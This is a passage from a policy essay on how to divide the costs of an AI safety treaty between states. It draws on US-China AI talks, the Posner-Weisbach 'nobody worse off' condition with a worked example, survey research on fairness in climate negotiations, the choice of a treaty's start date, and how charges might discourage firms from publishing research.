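Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the Chinese commerce ministry's description of the first round, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* gives the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the summit. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports Bessent's remarks on testing in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* covers the chip restrictions. Neither government put the Shenzhen understanding into a written statement, so nobody outside the two governments knows what counts as a major operation under it.

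The planned US-China incident channel will need a lot of work before it is useful. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. OpenAI waited 30 days before telling Australia about the Medicare breach, and a channel between Washington and Beijing wouldn't have helped Australia.

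These arrangements are much like capability-based duties. The two states with frontier developers would take on the same light duties, neither would pay the other, and neither would have to accept that it started anything. This is probably roughly what the real pioneer and the real latecomer can accept for now. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

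### A treaty that leaves nobody worse off

In their 2010 book *Climate Change Justice*, the law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach argue that a feasible climate treaty must leave every state better off in its own judgment, because no world government can force a state to sign. They call this condition International Paretianism, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. They think rich countries should do much more for poor ones, but usually not through a climate treaty.

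If $B_i$ is what state $i$ gains from a treaty, $C_i$ is what it gives up and $T_i$ is any payment it receives, the condition is roughly

$$B_i-C_i+T_i\ge 0 \quad\text{for every state, with}\quad \sum_i T_i=0$$

Payments can be negative, for states that pay. They must add up to zero because one state's receipt is another's expense.

Suppose the inspection treaty also stops some dangerous but profitable training, with these results:

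| State | Safety gained | Income given up | Balance before payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | 50 | 40 | +10 |
| Latecomer | 20 | 50 | −30 |
| Rich bystander | 25 | 0 | +25 |
| Poor bystander | 10 | 0 | +10 |

The treaty produces a net gain of 15, but the latecomer won't sign unless it receives at least 30. If the latecomer demands all 30 from the pioneer for having started the race, the pioneer ends up at −20 and leaves.

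The choice of fairness principle can still change how much each state gives. Under ability to pay, the rich bystander might give 25 and the pioneer 5. Under contributor-pays, the pioneer might give 10, the most it will accept, and the rich bystander 20. Both divisions satisfy Posner and Weisbach's condition, but the choice between them shifts only 5 units. Their condition therefore limits how much history can add to a pioneer's share.

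The philosopher Stephen Gardiner objects that this invites extortion. In the example, the latecomer collects 30 units for giving up something dangerous. If its firms start another dangerous project worth 10 units just before the talks, the latecomer will need 40. The pioneer and the rich bystander would rather leave than give more than 35 between them, so the poor bystander must contribute at least 5, although it has never trained a model. If the new project also frightens the others, they gain more from stopping it, and the latecomer can demand more from them.

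This has happened on a smaller scale. Some refrigerant factories, mostly in China and India, also produced HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas. Kyoto's carbon market let them sell credits for destroying it. Michael Wara, an American law scholar, estimated in 2007 that the credits would be worth about €4.7 billion, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Some factories later seemed to be making extra refrigerant so they would have more HFC-23 to destroy.

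Posner and Weisbach can answer that they describe what states will sign, not what states deserve, and that a perfectly fair treaty without the main polluters would do little for the poor. This is a strong reply for the next round of negotiations, but a weaker case for a permanent limit on what states will accept, because governments sometimes accept real losses for moral reasons. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years. But the 1833 law that abolished slavery in most of the empire passed because Parliament agreed to pay the slave owners £20 million. It paid nothing to the people they had enslaved, and few people would now call that settlement just.

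The condition also depends on what would happen without a treaty. If the pioneer could credibly threaten to cut off chips worth 30 units to the latecomer, the latecomer might sign without being paid. The American restrictions of November may partly have this effect, although Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the chips it could already buy.

A government's beliefs matter even more. If the pioneer's leaders think the danger is a hoax and put their safety gain at zero, the pioneer's balance falls from +10 to −40 and the total from +15 to −35. No set of payments can then make everyone willing to sign. Convincing that government that the risk is real would achieve far more than any improvement to the formula for sharing costs.

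States would most easily accept duties that demand little of them. Reporting incidents and keeping records of large training runs take little effort, and both frontier states gain if a warning stops an accident from being mistaken for an attack. States outside the frontier may also want something in return for their consent. Abungu and his co-authors point out that some countries in the South could host the data centres that train highly capable systems, so a treaty would need their governments to enforce it. Donors could offer the finance and technology that the G77 wants as part of the exchange. This would give poorer states much of what they are asking for without requiring donors to concede anything about the past.

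### Everyone's favourite principle is the cheap one

Studies of climate negotiations suggest that governments choose principles of fairness partly by what they would cost. In a 2010 article, the economist Andreas Lange and three co-authors used a worldwide survey of about 200 people involved in climate policy. Respondents said which principles, such as polluter-pays, ability to pay and equal emissions per person, they thought the main countries and regions supported. The researchers compared the answers with estimates of what each principle would cost. The less a principle would cost a region, the more the region seemed to support it. Respondents also tended to give more flattering reasons for their own region's position, such as a wish to advance the negotiations.

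The survey measured how people saw each region's position, so it can't show what the delegates privately believed. A 2011 study of American and Chinese students by Peter Kriss and colleagues comes closer to measuring belief. When the researchers named the two countries, each group thought a fair division of costs was one that favoured its own country. When they described the same countries without naming them, the disagreement largely disappeared.

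Citizens show a similar bias. Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues (2013) asked people in the United States and China to choose between rules based on past emissions, current emissions, income and an equal right to emit. In both countries, people tended to prefer a rule that cost their own country little.

In surveys about climate treaties, people care about how the cost is divided as well as how much they would pay. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) showed about 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States pairs of imaginary treaties that differed in features such as cost, membership and who paid. Support fell as the cost rose, but people preferred treaties that divided the cost by current or past emissions to ones that charged only the rich countries. More recently, Adrien Fabre and colleagues asked about 8,000 people in the United States and four European countries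 about a worldwide limit on emissions, with the revenue shared equally among all adults. About 76% of the Europeans and 54% of the Americans supported it, even though the researchers told the Americans that it would cost a typical person there $85 a month.

These results apply only partly to AI. Cost would probably matter much less for an inspection fund. Even the largest American bill for the $1 billion fund, $909 million, is less than $3 a person per year. A training cap could cost firms far more in lost income, and an AI treaty that caused visible losses might meet the same resistance as an expensive climate treaty. Views on historical responsibility are also probably easier to change for AI than for climate, because people have heard about carbon emissions for decades, but few voters could say which country the Transformer paper came from.

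Self-interest also doesn't predict the G77's position. In the illustrative fund, states outside the five named would pay $523 million under the UN scale and nothing under the past-contribution measure. Lange's results suggest that most of them would demand the past-contribution measure. They aren't doing so, which is some evidence that they care more about access to AI than about a modest bill for inspectors, or that they haven't yet thought about the bill.

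Kriss's result may be the most useful one for negotiators. Delegates can't forget which country they represent, but they don't know which countries will lead in AI ten years from now. They might find it easier to agree on a charge for future contributions, which any of them might have to pay, than on a charge for contributions made in 2017, because everybody already knows who would pay that one.

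### When the clock starts

A rule based on past contributions needs a date from which they count, and announcing that date can change what firms do. In April 2009 the British government announced that its top rate of income tax would rise from 40% to 50% a year later. The tax authority later estimated that people had taken £16 billion to £18 billion of income early to avoid the higher rate.

AI developers could do the same with training runs. Suppose the parties announce in March that contributions will count from the following January. A firm that had planned a huge run for that February would have reason to finish it by December, perhaps by testing less. A rule that let developers keep models built before a future date would encourage the same rush.

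If the start date for counting contributions has already passed, firms can't rush to train models before it. The British government took this approach in October 2024, when it raised the main rates of capital gains tax on the day it announced the increase. An AI treaty could count contributions from the day the talks open, even if the parties take three years to sign. Firms would then know throughout the negotiations that new training might add to their country's duties. Delegates would have to keep the date secret until that day, which would be difficult if the talks took months to arrange.

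The date could be much earlier, such as 2017 or 2012. That wouldn't cause a race either, but fairness would be the only argument for it.

If a treaty let each state use 80% of the computing power it used in a base year, a state that had already slowed down for safety would get a smaller allowance than one that hadn't. A government that expected this rule might therefore put off a sensible pause until after the base year. Negotiators could avoid this by using an average of several past years, or by adding back to a state's base-year figure the computing power it gave up in a documented pause.

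### Charging for what firms published

Published research is among the best-documented contributions by pioneers, so a strict contributor-pays rule could discourage firms from publishing. In the power cut, the pioneer owed 25 units under the averaging method because one of its firms had published a training method. Suppose another firm is considering publishing a similar method and sees a 2% chance of the same bill, which its government would pass on to it. The expected cost is 0.5 units. If publishing would bring the firm only 0.3 units in reputation and new recruits, it will keep the method to itself.

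Even if the charge covers only old papers, firms may reasonably expect a later treaty to charge for this year's papers too. A promise not to do so may not reassure them, because later governments can change it.

The charge would be working as intended if it persuaded a firm not to release model weights that would help people attack hospitals. But it might also discourage firms from publishing ways to detect such attacks or disclosing how they trained a model, and inspectors need both kinds of information. The charge would also hurt the countries that the historical argument is supposed to help. The South Centre wants governments to promote open-source AI so that poorer countries can adapt it to their own languages and needs, and Chinese companies now supply many of the best open models.

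Negotiators could exempt safety research and count only the release of model weights above a danger threshold toward a country's duties. They could also base duties on computing power, so that a firm that trained a model in secret would add as much to its country's duties as one that trained the same model and published everything. Firms could not then reduce those duties by withholding a paper, though they would have more reason to hide their chips.
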